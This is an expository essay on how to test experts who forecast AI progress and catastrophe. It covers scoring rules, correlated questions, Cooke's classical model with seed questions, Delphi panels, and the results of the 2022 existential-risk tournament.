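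Even a good scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their average score. In a tournament that rewards only the top scorer, an extreme forecast may improve a forecaster's chance of winning while worsening their expected score. A company scientist whose job depends on calling a product safe may not care about the score at all.

### An expert who is 90% sure

Suppose an expert answers 20 yes-or-no questions about AI, says they are 90% sure of each answer, and gets 13 right. For simplicity, the tester codes each outcome as 1 if the expert's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is

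(13 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81)/20 = 5.80/20 = 0.29.

Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the expert did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing. The expert also did worse on the logarithmic score, with 0.87 against 0.69 for always saying 50%. If the expert's 90% had been accurate, the expected Brier score would have been 0.09.

The score can be split into three parts to show what went wrong. The tester groups together all of the forecasts that gave the same probability, and then

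Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty.

*Calibration error* is the squared gap between the stated probability in each group and how often the outcome happened in that group, averaged over all forecasts. *Discrimination* is the squared gap between how often the outcome happened in each group and how often it happened overall, also averaged over all forecasts. It has a minus sign because greater discrimination improves the score. *Outcome uncertainty* is the outcome's overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, which the forecaster can't control.

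All 20 forecasts here are in one group, with a stated probability of 0.90 and an actual rate of 0.65.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | (0.90 − 0.65)² | 0.0625 |
| Discrimination | (0.65 − 0.65)² | 0 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.65 × 0.35 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.0625 − 0 + 0.2275 | 0.29 |

Discrimination is zero because the expert was equally sure of every answer, which gave no clue about which ones were wrong. The expert may still have been able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose they predicted that ten events would happen, of which seven did, and that ten others would not, of which four did, again giving 13 right answers. If the tester codes each outcome by whether the event happened, the forecasts fall into a 90% group and a 10% group, and the parts become 0.065 − 0.0225 + 0.2475. The total is still 0.29, but discrimination is slightly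 above zero because the events the expert expected happened more often than the others. A tester should therefore say which coding they used before reporting that an expert has no discrimination.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the expert's score. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting 13 or fewer right would be about 0.2%, so the expert was almost certainly overconfident. It is much less clear whether they have any skill, because someone flipping a coin would get at least 13 right about 13% of the time.

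### When twenty questions are worth five

The 0.2% figure holds only if getting one question wrong has no bearing on getting the next one wrong. That is often not true of questions about AI. If an expert forecasts 20 benchmark results for next year and progress is faster than they expected, many of the forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

A standard approximation for the number of independent questions that would carry as much information is

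*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between being right on one question and being right on another. With 20 questions, a correlation of only about 0.16 brings the effective number down to five. The nearest equivalent to 13 right out of 20 is then three out of five. If the expert's 90% were accurate, the chance of three or fewer right out of five would be

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.081, or about 8%.

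This 8% chance is about 34 times the earlier figure and too high to rule out bad luck, even though the expert's answers and Brier score have not changed. The calculation is rough, because nobody actually saw three right answers out of five and a tester can usually only guess at the correlation. But ignoring the correlation amounts to assuming it is zero.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and domain experts both gave low average probabilities to the actual results on four AI benchmarks. A single mistake about the pace of progress could explain most of that.

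When questions depend on one another, a forecaster can also look good by luck. Suppose one expert is convinced that AI progress will stall and another that it will speed up, and each answers 20 questions about next year's benchmarks. Whichever way the trend goes, one will score well and the other badly, mostly because of a single belief. The tester can learn more by spreading questions over several years and over subjects that don't move together, such as benchmark scores, new laws and the number of accidents. Questions that clearly depend on one trend should count as a cluster.

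### How to look good without being good

A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing much. In the earlier example of ten events, three of which happened, the perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 30% every time would have a Brier score of 0.21. The badly calibrated one, who said 60% for the three that happened and 40% for the rest, would have a better score, 0.16.

*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives a starker example from sports. Because one team wins and the other loses, giving every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a bettor no information. A forecaster who calls every game with complete certainty and is wrong 1% of the time is slightly overconfident, but has a Brier score of 0.01, which is much better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%.

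Easy questions can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Suppose the expert who scored 0.29 also answers 80 trivial questions, such as whether any AI company will release a product next month, and gives a probability of 99% to the right answer each time. The expert's average over all 100 questions falls to 0.058, which looks excellent, but the expert is no better at the hard ones. Comparing the expert with a baseline on the same questions helps, because the baseline will also do well on the easy ones.

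For the same reason, two people's scores are hard to compare if they answered different questions. On ForecastBench's accuracy index, always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. According to Harford, superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems 68.8, but the superforecasters answered in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but by its own account the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

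An expert's record can also look better than it should because some forecasts are missing. If the expert who got 13 out of 20 right dropped four of the wrong answers, the record would be 13 out of 16, with a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than 0.25. Such omissions need not be dishonest. People remember their successes, journalists quote the predictions that came true, and an expert may decline questions they find difficult. In a fair test, the organizers give everyone the same questions and decide in advance how to score a blank, for instance by counting it as 50%.

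A public record that someone else compiles makes it harder for forecasters to hide failures, but they still choose what to predict. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database that uses AI to collect tens of thousands of public predictions and mark them right or wrong. It ranks people by the *Wilson score*, a cautious estimate of accuracy that gives credit for making more predictions. On one common version, someone with 80 right out of 100 gets 0.71, while someone with nine out of ten gets only 0.60. The score accounts for the number of predictions but not for their difficulty, so a pundit who makes 100 safe predictions can outrank one who makes 100 daring ones. Tabarrok, an economist who was surprised to be ranked first, also warns that some entries seem to be remarks about current events rather than predictions.

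### One million forecasts

People can be well calibrated about hard questions. In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University, published the largest study of this so far in *PNAS*. *The knowability of the future*, their preprint, compared about a million forecasts with what happened, covering 12 domains and periods from hours to years. The forecasts came from three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) and from Metaculus, a site that combines people's probability estimates. Overall, the forecasts were very well calibrated.

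The forecasts were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Overall, they were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through the time a question was open, when much of the relevant news had yet to come out. Accuracy then improved, mainly because forecasters got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

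Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, says of the match between probabilities and outcomes, "Can't beat that." Decker finds the excitement annoying, because calibration alone doesn't show that a market's forecasts contain information. He is right about calibration, but discrimination improved as events approached, which suggests that these forecasts did contain information. In Decker's own Brier score comparisons, markets also consistently beat every alternative forecast he tried except sports betting odds.

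Average calibration across all subjects can hide much variation. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varied with the subject and with how far in the future the event was. The most common problem was persistent underconfidence, meaning prices too close to 50%.

The *PNAS* study does not establish that forecasts about AI are generally too high, because "technology" covers much more than AI. On the four AI benchmarks in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the forecasts were too low. The study also measured crowds, whose members' errors can cancel out, so it is weak evidence about any one person. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* provides better evidence that individuals can be well calibrated. Thousands of people forecast hundreds of events over three years,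 and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. However, the organizers had designed the questions and the way people worked together to improve the forecasts, and most AI experts get less help than that.

### Forecasts of rare catastrophes

A safe decade would barely help to choose between the earlier 10% and 1% forecasts of extinction, and a safe century does little better with forecasts that are much further apart. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at 20% and another puts it at 0.12%, figures close to those that worried and skeptical forecasters have given in practice. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 167, but a century without a catastrophe would favor the skeptic by only

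0.9988/0.80 = 1.25 to 1.

A catastrophe that left somebody alive to keep score would favor the worried forecaster by

0.20/0.0012 = 167 to 1.

The logarithmic score gives the same comparison, because the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores on a question is the logarithm of these odds. The skeptic would be ahead by 0.22 after a safe century and behind by 5.1 after a catastrophe. The Brier score makes the second difference look much smaller (0.64 for the worried forecaster and 0.998 for the skeptic), so it is a poor choice for comparing very small probabilities.

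People who have to make decisions about AI now can't wait a century for the outcome. If both forecasters spread their predicted risk evenly over the hundred years, ten safe years would raise someone's confidence that the skeptic is right from 50% to only about 50.6%. Even if each century were an independent trial, it would take 14 safe centuries in a row to favor the skeptic by 20 to 1.

When a rare event can happen in many places, a tester can get around this by combining the results from all of them. Suppose the same two forecasters gave 20% and 0.12% to a serious accident next year at each of 20 unrelated factories. If none had an accident, the evidence after one year would favor the lower forecast by about 85 to 1. Testers can't do this with extinction because there is only one human species. They can combine results for smaller AI accidents instead, but skill at predicting those may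 not carry over to predicting extinction.

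## Testing experts on questions whose answers are known

A tester who can't wait years to see whether forecasts come true can instead use seed questions, whose answers the tester already knows. Experts give a range for each answer, and the tester checks whether the true answers fall inside those ranges about as often as the experts said they would.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a seed question from a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the study, 48 experts were asked how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. Few people could have known that the answer was 200, but someone who understands food safety should be able to give a range that probably contains the answer and is still narrow enough to be useful.

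### Choosing the questions

The best seed questions are about the same subject as the target question and have answers that nobody knows yet. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of a panel estimating what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the panel meets in November, the tester can ask about recent vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. Unpublished records are a reasonable substitute. Sometimes the tester has to ask about a closely related subject instead. When a parasite had only just reached a new species of oyster, testers asked about the same parasite in a different oyster species and a related parasite in the newly infected one.

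Seed questions should also take the same form as the target question. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect people who are good at one kind of estimate to be good at another. They cite two studies in which experts who gave better ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The seed questions should be varied and require judgment, because a memory test shows only who remembers the figures. The traditional advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel that spends a day or more on up to 35 target questions.

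Very small counts make poor seed questions when experts must give a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. If an expert's best guess is that one of ten coral reefs will become diseased, the only lower whole number is zero, and the number of diseased reefs can't be less than zero. Percentages close to 0 or 100 cause similar problems.

Suppose a panel has to estimate how many deaths in 2035 official investigations will blame on AI systems that acted against their operators' instructions. The tester might consider these four seed questions:

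| Seed question | What is good about it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| In an unpublished government evaluation, in what percentage of 500 runs did the model evade a restriction? | It is about the kind of behavior that could cause the deaths. | Some panelists may have heard the result, and it depends heavily on details of the test. |
| How many incidents from next quarter will a named public database list by a fixed date? | Nobody knows the answer yet, and it is a count, like the target. | The count depends on press coverage and on how fast the database's editors work, as well as on how much harm AI does. |
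| What percentage of a named hacking benchmark will the best public model solve by June 30? | The answer will come soon, and more capable models could do more damage. | If models already solve 95%, there is little left to estimate. Someone can also know a lot about capabilities and little about accidents. |
| How many accidental releases of dangerous germs did laboratories report last year, according to a regulator's report due next month? | It is about rare failures of safeguards. | A good AI researcher may know nothing about laboratory accidents. |

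The tester can fix some of these problems by giving everyone the same description of the evaluation, leaving out panelists who worked on it, and choosing a harder benchmark. If an answer is already on record, a facilitator should be with the experts as they respond, in person or by video, so that nobody looks it up. But none of the four questions is about anything as rare or as distant as the target.

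### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It scores experts on seed questions, then gives more weight to the better scorers' answers to the target questions. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Cooke called it "classical" because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. The hypothesis is that the expert's probabilities are right, and the tester checks how well the answers fit it.

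For each quantity, experts give three numbers. They think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first (the 5% point), a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. An expert might give 60, 75 and 90 for next June's score on a benchmark. The three points create four intervals, and if the expert's probabilities are right, true values should fall into them in the proportions

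*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After *N* seed questions, the tester counts how many true values fell into each interval and divides by *N* to get the actual shares, *s*. The gap between *s* and *p* is

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where an empty interval adds nothing. *I* is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they move apart. The *calibration score* is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*N* × *I*. The chi-square distribution describes roughly how large 2*N* × *I* would get by luck alone if the expert's probabilities were right. A calibration score near zero therefore means that luck is a poor explanation for the misses. Unlike with the Brier score, higher is better.

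Suppose Leah and Omar each answer ten seed questions. Three of the true values fall below Leah's 5% points, two fall in each of her middle intervals, and three fall above her 95% points. For Leah,

*I* = 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751,

so 2*N* × *I* is 15.0 and her calibration score is about 0.002. Omar's counts are 0, 5, 4 and 1. His *I* is 0.075, 2*N* × *I* is 1.5, and his score is about 0.68. Leah's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, while Omar's missed it once, which is what 90% ranges should do.

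Small differences between good scores mean very little. With ten seed questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four intervals. Hanea and Nane compare a hypothetical expert who gets this score with another who gives the same ranges but has four middle estimates that are exactly right. The second expert scores only 0.39, because an answer equal to the middle estimate counts as falling in the interval below it. They suggest treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good.

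A ten-question test will also miss many overconfident people. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 on ten questions and a 36% chance on five. A perfectly calibrated expert would score below 0.05 on ten questions about 3% of the time. On ten questions, a score below 0.05 therefore favors this degree of overconfidence over perfect calibration by about 17 to 1, but a score above 0.05 favors perfect calibration by only about 2 to 1.

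Experts could avoid ever missing by giving absurdly wide ranges. If the truth fell in each of the two middle intervals five times, they would have a calibration score of 0.55 despite having told the tester almost nothing. So the classical model also has an *information score*, which measures how tightly an expert concentrates their probability. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's three points and the true value, and extends it at each end by 10% of its length. (For a percentage, the range can simply be 0 to 100.) If *r* is the share of that range in each of an expert's four intervals, the information score for the question is

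Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

and the analyst averages this over all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, points at 30, 50 and 70 give *r* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) and a score of 0.55. Points at 40, 50 and 60 give 1.15. The truth doesn't enter into the formula except through the overall range, so it is possible to be very informative and wrong every time.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a third expert, Priya, joins the panel and the cutoff is 0.05.

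| Expert | Counts | Typical points | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leah | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 45, 50, 55 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |
| Omar | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 40, 50, 60 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 63% |
| Priya | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 37% |

Leah would have had about 0.3% of the weight even without a cutoff. The weights depend mostly on calibration, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually don't. Omar and Priya are both well calibrated, but Omar gets more weight because his ranges are narrower.

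Analysts usually try different cutoffs and keep the one that gives the combined answer the best score. This can leave good experts with no weight. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, says that a smaller group's answers already cover what these experts would have added, so they are not "rejected". To detect incompetence, analysts should therefore use each expert's calibration score rather than the weight, which depends on who else was on the panel.

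The final step is to average the experts' probability distributions using the weights. Averaging the three points instead can produce a range where no expert expects the answer to be. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6. On the ground beef question, the average of the 48 middle estimates was 533, while the middle of the combined distribution was close to the true value of 200, with or without performance weights.

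### When one cause moves every answer

The calibration score is calculated as if each question were a separate test, which can be badly misleading. Suppose all ten seed questions ask how often different AI models broke a rule, and the same automatic grader judged every model. An unusually strict grader would raise all ten of the values used as correct answers.

In the most extreme case, all ten true values always land in the same interval. An expert whose probabilities were right for each question on its own would then have a 5% chance of seeing every true value land above their 95% points, which would give them a calibration score of less than one in a trillion. Even if every true value landed in the same middle interval, the score would be only 0.001, so the expert would fail whichever interval the values landed in.

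A more realistic example is an expert who expects slow progress in AI and then sees it speed up. If their counts were 0, 2, 3 and 5, their calibration score would be 0.0006. A worried expert who expected too much progress, with counts of 5, 3, 2 and 0, would get the same score. But if the correlation between questions were 0.26, these ten questions would be equivalent to about three independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of forecasts. Using *N* = 3 with the same shares raises the score to about 0.16, which is no longer a failing score.

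Cooke addresses this issue in the 2016 supplement, where he argues that independence is something the client wants, not an assumption about how the expert thinks. If seeing the first few answers would make an expert widen all their other ranges, the expert still had something to learn, and the client would prefer someone who didn't. That is a good reason to give the expert less weight, but it is weak evidence that they are overconfident about everything.

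### How experts have done

Most experts fail these tests. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies carried out after 2006, in which 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters had calibration scores below 0.05. Hanea and Nane report almost the same share, 73%, for 322 experts in earlier studies. These experts had been through a selection process, and their subjects included volcanoes, air traffic control and infectious disease, so an AI expert who failed would not be unusual.

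Combining experts' answers helps a great deal. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combined answers from 74 studies, including some that gave every expert equal weight, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. The performance-weighted combinations had an advantage, because the same questions were used to set their weights and to score them.

Researchers use cross-validation to find out whether a good score predicts anything. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) used 80% of the questions to set the weights and compared the result with equal weighting on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later found that they did better in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally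 good, performance weights would do that well by chance about twice in ten million tries.

These wins were on the product of the calibration and information scores. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but considerably more informative. The main benefit of weighting was therefore narrower ranges. That calibration was only slightly worse is still evidence of skill, because if the top scorers had only been lucky, their narrower ranges should have missed the true values much more often on new questions.

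The evidence for the method as a whole is stronger than the evidence for its rating of any one expert. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Seven of the experts got all of the weight with some sets and none with others.

Another possibility is that experts' scores differ only because of distractions, fatigue and the luck of which questions come up. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, call this the *random expert hypothesis*. To test it, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers to each question among imaginary experts. If the hypothesis is right, this shuffling should make no difference to the panel's scores.

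If skill is real, shuffling can lower a panel's average score. Suppose a panel has two experts. One has counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and a score of 0.83. The other misses every time, with counts of 5, 0, 0 and 5, and a score of practically zero. Their average is 0.41. If shuffling divides the hits and misses evenly, both of the resulting imaginary experts have counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 and score badly, so the average falls to 0.002.

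Marti and colleagues made 1,000 shuffled panels for each of 44 studies. In 16 studies, the real panel's average score was higher than those of more than 95% of the shuffled panels. By luck, this should have happened in only about two. Cooke and colleagues found the same result in 20 of 49 studies. They estimate that the random expert hypothesis may still be true of about a fifth of the panels, whose experts may be about equally good or equally bad.

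Shuffling can show that the same people tend to do well across questions, but not that their performance lasts. Someone might do badly on every question because they lack skill or because they were tired all day, and shuffling would break up the pattern in either case. To rule out tiredness, a tester would have to question the same people again on another day.

### Clemen's objections

The best-known critic of the classical model is the decision analyst Robert Clemen. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he asked whether performance weights work on questions that were not used to set them, and whether the method encourages experts to state their honest beliefs on each question.

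Clemen removed one seed question at a time, weighted the experts by their performance on the others, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win at least nine studies 21% of the time.

Cooke replied that removing single questions is unfair to performance weights, and later explained why with a coin. Suppose one expert says that it has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses include an extra head, so the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to

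0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

But the toss to predict is the missing tail, and this forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite mistake. Removing a question shifts the weights toward whoever did worse on it.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the seed questions in each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. These were not fully independent, because each panel appeared twice, but the later cross-validation with more studies also favored performance weights. Cooke's argument seems stronger, but most of the favorable evidence comes from Cooke and close collaborators, and other researchers who applied Clemen's procedure to 40 studies found no significant difference. However, Colson and Cooke say that those researchers' earlier figures don't match the published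 data.

Clemen's concern that the scoring may reward dishonest answers is harder to dismiss. Cooke has shown that experts do best in the long run by stating percentiles that match their beliefs, but this applies to a large set of questions taken together. On ten questions, an expert who gives enormous ranges every time might score 0.55. The same expert could score 0.83 by doing this on only eight and deliberately setting one of the other ranges too high and one too low.

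A tester could avoid this by scoring every question separately and adding up the results, as the Brier score does. Cooke objects to this, giving the example of two forecasters who predict rain on 1,000 days, both using every probability from 5% to 95% equally often. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains when they say less than 50% and always rains when they say more. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

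Cooke treats this as a flaw in adding up separate scores. But most people would rather have the second forecaster's advice about whether to take an umbrella, and that forecaster's only fault is too little confidence. Unrecognized incompetence involves too much confidence, so a tester should check whether the expert's ranges were too narrow before treating a low calibration score as a warning.

### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

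The classical model depends on skill carrying over from seed questions to the target question, which testers can rarely check directly. Colson and Cooke point out that clients turn to experts because they can't observe the answer, and usually still can't afterward. Cross-validation shows only that skill carries over from some seed questions to others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the target questions if something particular to the seed questions caused the differences between experts.

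The gap between what seed questions test and what experts are asked to judge is especially wide for AI catastrophe. The classical model tests whether 5% of true values fall above an expert's 95th percentile estimates. An expert who gives catastrophe a probability of one in a thousand is making a claim about a much rarer event. A tester would need about 3,000 independent seed questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event that rare.

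The classical model, as analysts normally use it, deals with quantities, so it also fits poorly with a question about one yes-or-no event, such as "What is the probability that AI kills a million people by 2035?" Hanea and Nane note that a version for events exists, but analysts have rarely applied it and it needs many more seed questions. They also advise against mixing questions about events with questions about quantities. Asking about the number of deaths in 2035 would fit the method better, but analysts would still be interested almost entirely in the extreme upper end of the answer.

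Breaking the risk into parts that have good seed questions can narrow the gap. A panel on AI-assisted hacking could estimate the number of attackers, how often an attack succeeds and the cost of a successful one. Insurers and police forces have unpublished figures on similar quantities. The seed questions would test the experts' estimates of the parts, but not whether the parts are the right ones or whether anyone has combined them correctly.

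This uncertainty weakens good scores as evidence more than bad ones. If an expert's ranges are much too narrow on near-term questions in their own field, and a single shared cause doesn't explain the misses, there is little reason to expect better ranges on a harder question. A good score removes that particular worry but doesn't show that the expert can estimate the chance of catastrophe.

### What AI risk panels do instead

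Panels on AI risk usually rely on some form of the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, often giving reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts can then revise their own. After two or more rounds, the facilitator usually averages the answers, giving each expert equal weight.

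The method keeps senior people from dominating and lets experts share facts that only one of them knew. But it doesn't test whether anyone is good at the task. If eight of ten panelists are overconfident, the other two will see from the summary that their ranges are unusually wide and may narrow them.

Experts don't always revise their ratings either. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used a modified Delphi method to judge what AI systems could do. Experts completed a survey, discussed the results online for three hours and were then free to change their ratings. In the study where they were invited to complete the survey again, none did, although experts had often said at the meeting how they would change their answers.

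Baret and colleagues also compare Delphi with a related method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make estimates on their own, discuss them, and then estimate again. In the version they describe, experts also answer seed questions, which determine how much weight each expert gets. They warn that valid performance weights are hard to obtain and that scoring experts may alienate them. Alienating experts is a problem for an organization that needs busy people to volunteer, though it could reduce the problem by keeping individual scores private.

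SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk, used IDEA in building models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the quantities for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the true value lay between the bounds. Superforecasters led the discussion between rounds. That scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with data on real incidents. Its questions are already close to the form the classical model needs, so adding 15 seed questions about attack rates and losses should be fairly easy.

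MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, probably had the largest of these panels. The experts judged 24 types of risk. For 18 of them, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance that the risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of a norm such as privacy.

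Averaging across 272 experts reduces the effect of any one person's odd answer, but it can't show whether the experts are well calibrated. They gave probabilities for levels of harm, so the most suitable seed questions would also ask for probabilities, such as the chance that losses from a particular kind of AI fraud will exceed a certain amount next year.

None of the AI risk panels described here reports scoring its human experts on seed questions. Wen and colleagues did something similar by scoring AI researchers' predictions of experimental results, but they were not checking estimates of risk.

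One AI risk study checks its panelists against known answers, but the panelists are language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave each copy of a model a different expert persona. They then hid one AI system's result on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it from the other systems' results. For the two most advanced models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other systems.

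Lorenz and Fritz also checked whether the estimates depended on relevant evidence. When they hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation fell below zero on two of the benchmarks. The models were evidently using prior information about particular AI systems, which is appropriate for this task but would help less with a new system.

The panelists' ranges were much less impressive than their estimates, containing the true result only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals, and the panelists had not committed to any particular level of confidence. But a risk analyst who treated them as 90% ranges would be badly overconfident and could not tell this from the high correlations.

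Lorenz and Fritz also compared their models with human panels, including SaferAI's, and found agreement on most quantities. This agreement doesn't show which panel to trust where they disagree, because only the models had been tested on questions with known answers. One gap in the ransomware estimates came from an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after Lorenz and Fritz clarified it. A similarly ambiguous seed question could make a competent expert look incompetent, so testers should try their questions on a few specialists who won't be on the panel.

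## What past forecasts about AI show

Researchers have scored several large sets of forecasts about AI against what happened. Most of the forecasts, including many by leading AI researchers and by people with outstanding forecasting records, predicted slower progress than occurred. Some were about right, and a few famous ones predicted much faster progress than occurred. These errors don't show that most people who forecast AI are incompetent, because a mistake that nearly everyone makes is poor evidence about any one forecaster's competence, and a sensible forecast can also turn out wrong.

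### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. There were 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about threats to humanity's survival. By mid-2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of them.

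Four of those answers concerned what AI systems could do. Three were about performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

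| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But faster progress in language models could have caused all four. However closely they were linked, the chance of all four happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. So the superforecasters as a group were probably wrong about the odds, while bad luck is a more plausible explanation for the experts. These group figures don't show how any individual did.

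The participants expected too much progress on climate technology, so they were not simply people who expect technology to move slowly. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air was 60 times too high.

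Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

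Individual participants in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many participants lost to the trend rule, so losing to it in this tournament is weak evidence that an expert is unusually incompetent.

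### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The organizers also found that accurate short-run forecasters did not share a view of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero.

Because of this, neither people who worry about extinction risk nor people who dismiss it can cite the tournament as evidence that the other side forecasts badly. Picking the tournament's most accurate participants also would not have told a policymaker which estimate of extinction risk to use.

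It doesn't follow that forecasting skill is useless for judging catastrophes. A real relationship would have been hard to see, because scores on 38 questions depend partly on luck. Suppose the correlation between people's true short-run skill and their estimates of risk were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in their scores came from skill. The correlation with their scores would then be

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15.

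With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation is also about 0.15, so researchers would miss this relationship about half the time. The participants were all chosen for expertise or a good record, and a group with more poor forecasters might have shown a clearer pattern.

Even a strong correlation would not have settled the argument about extinction, since skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may not carry over to it.

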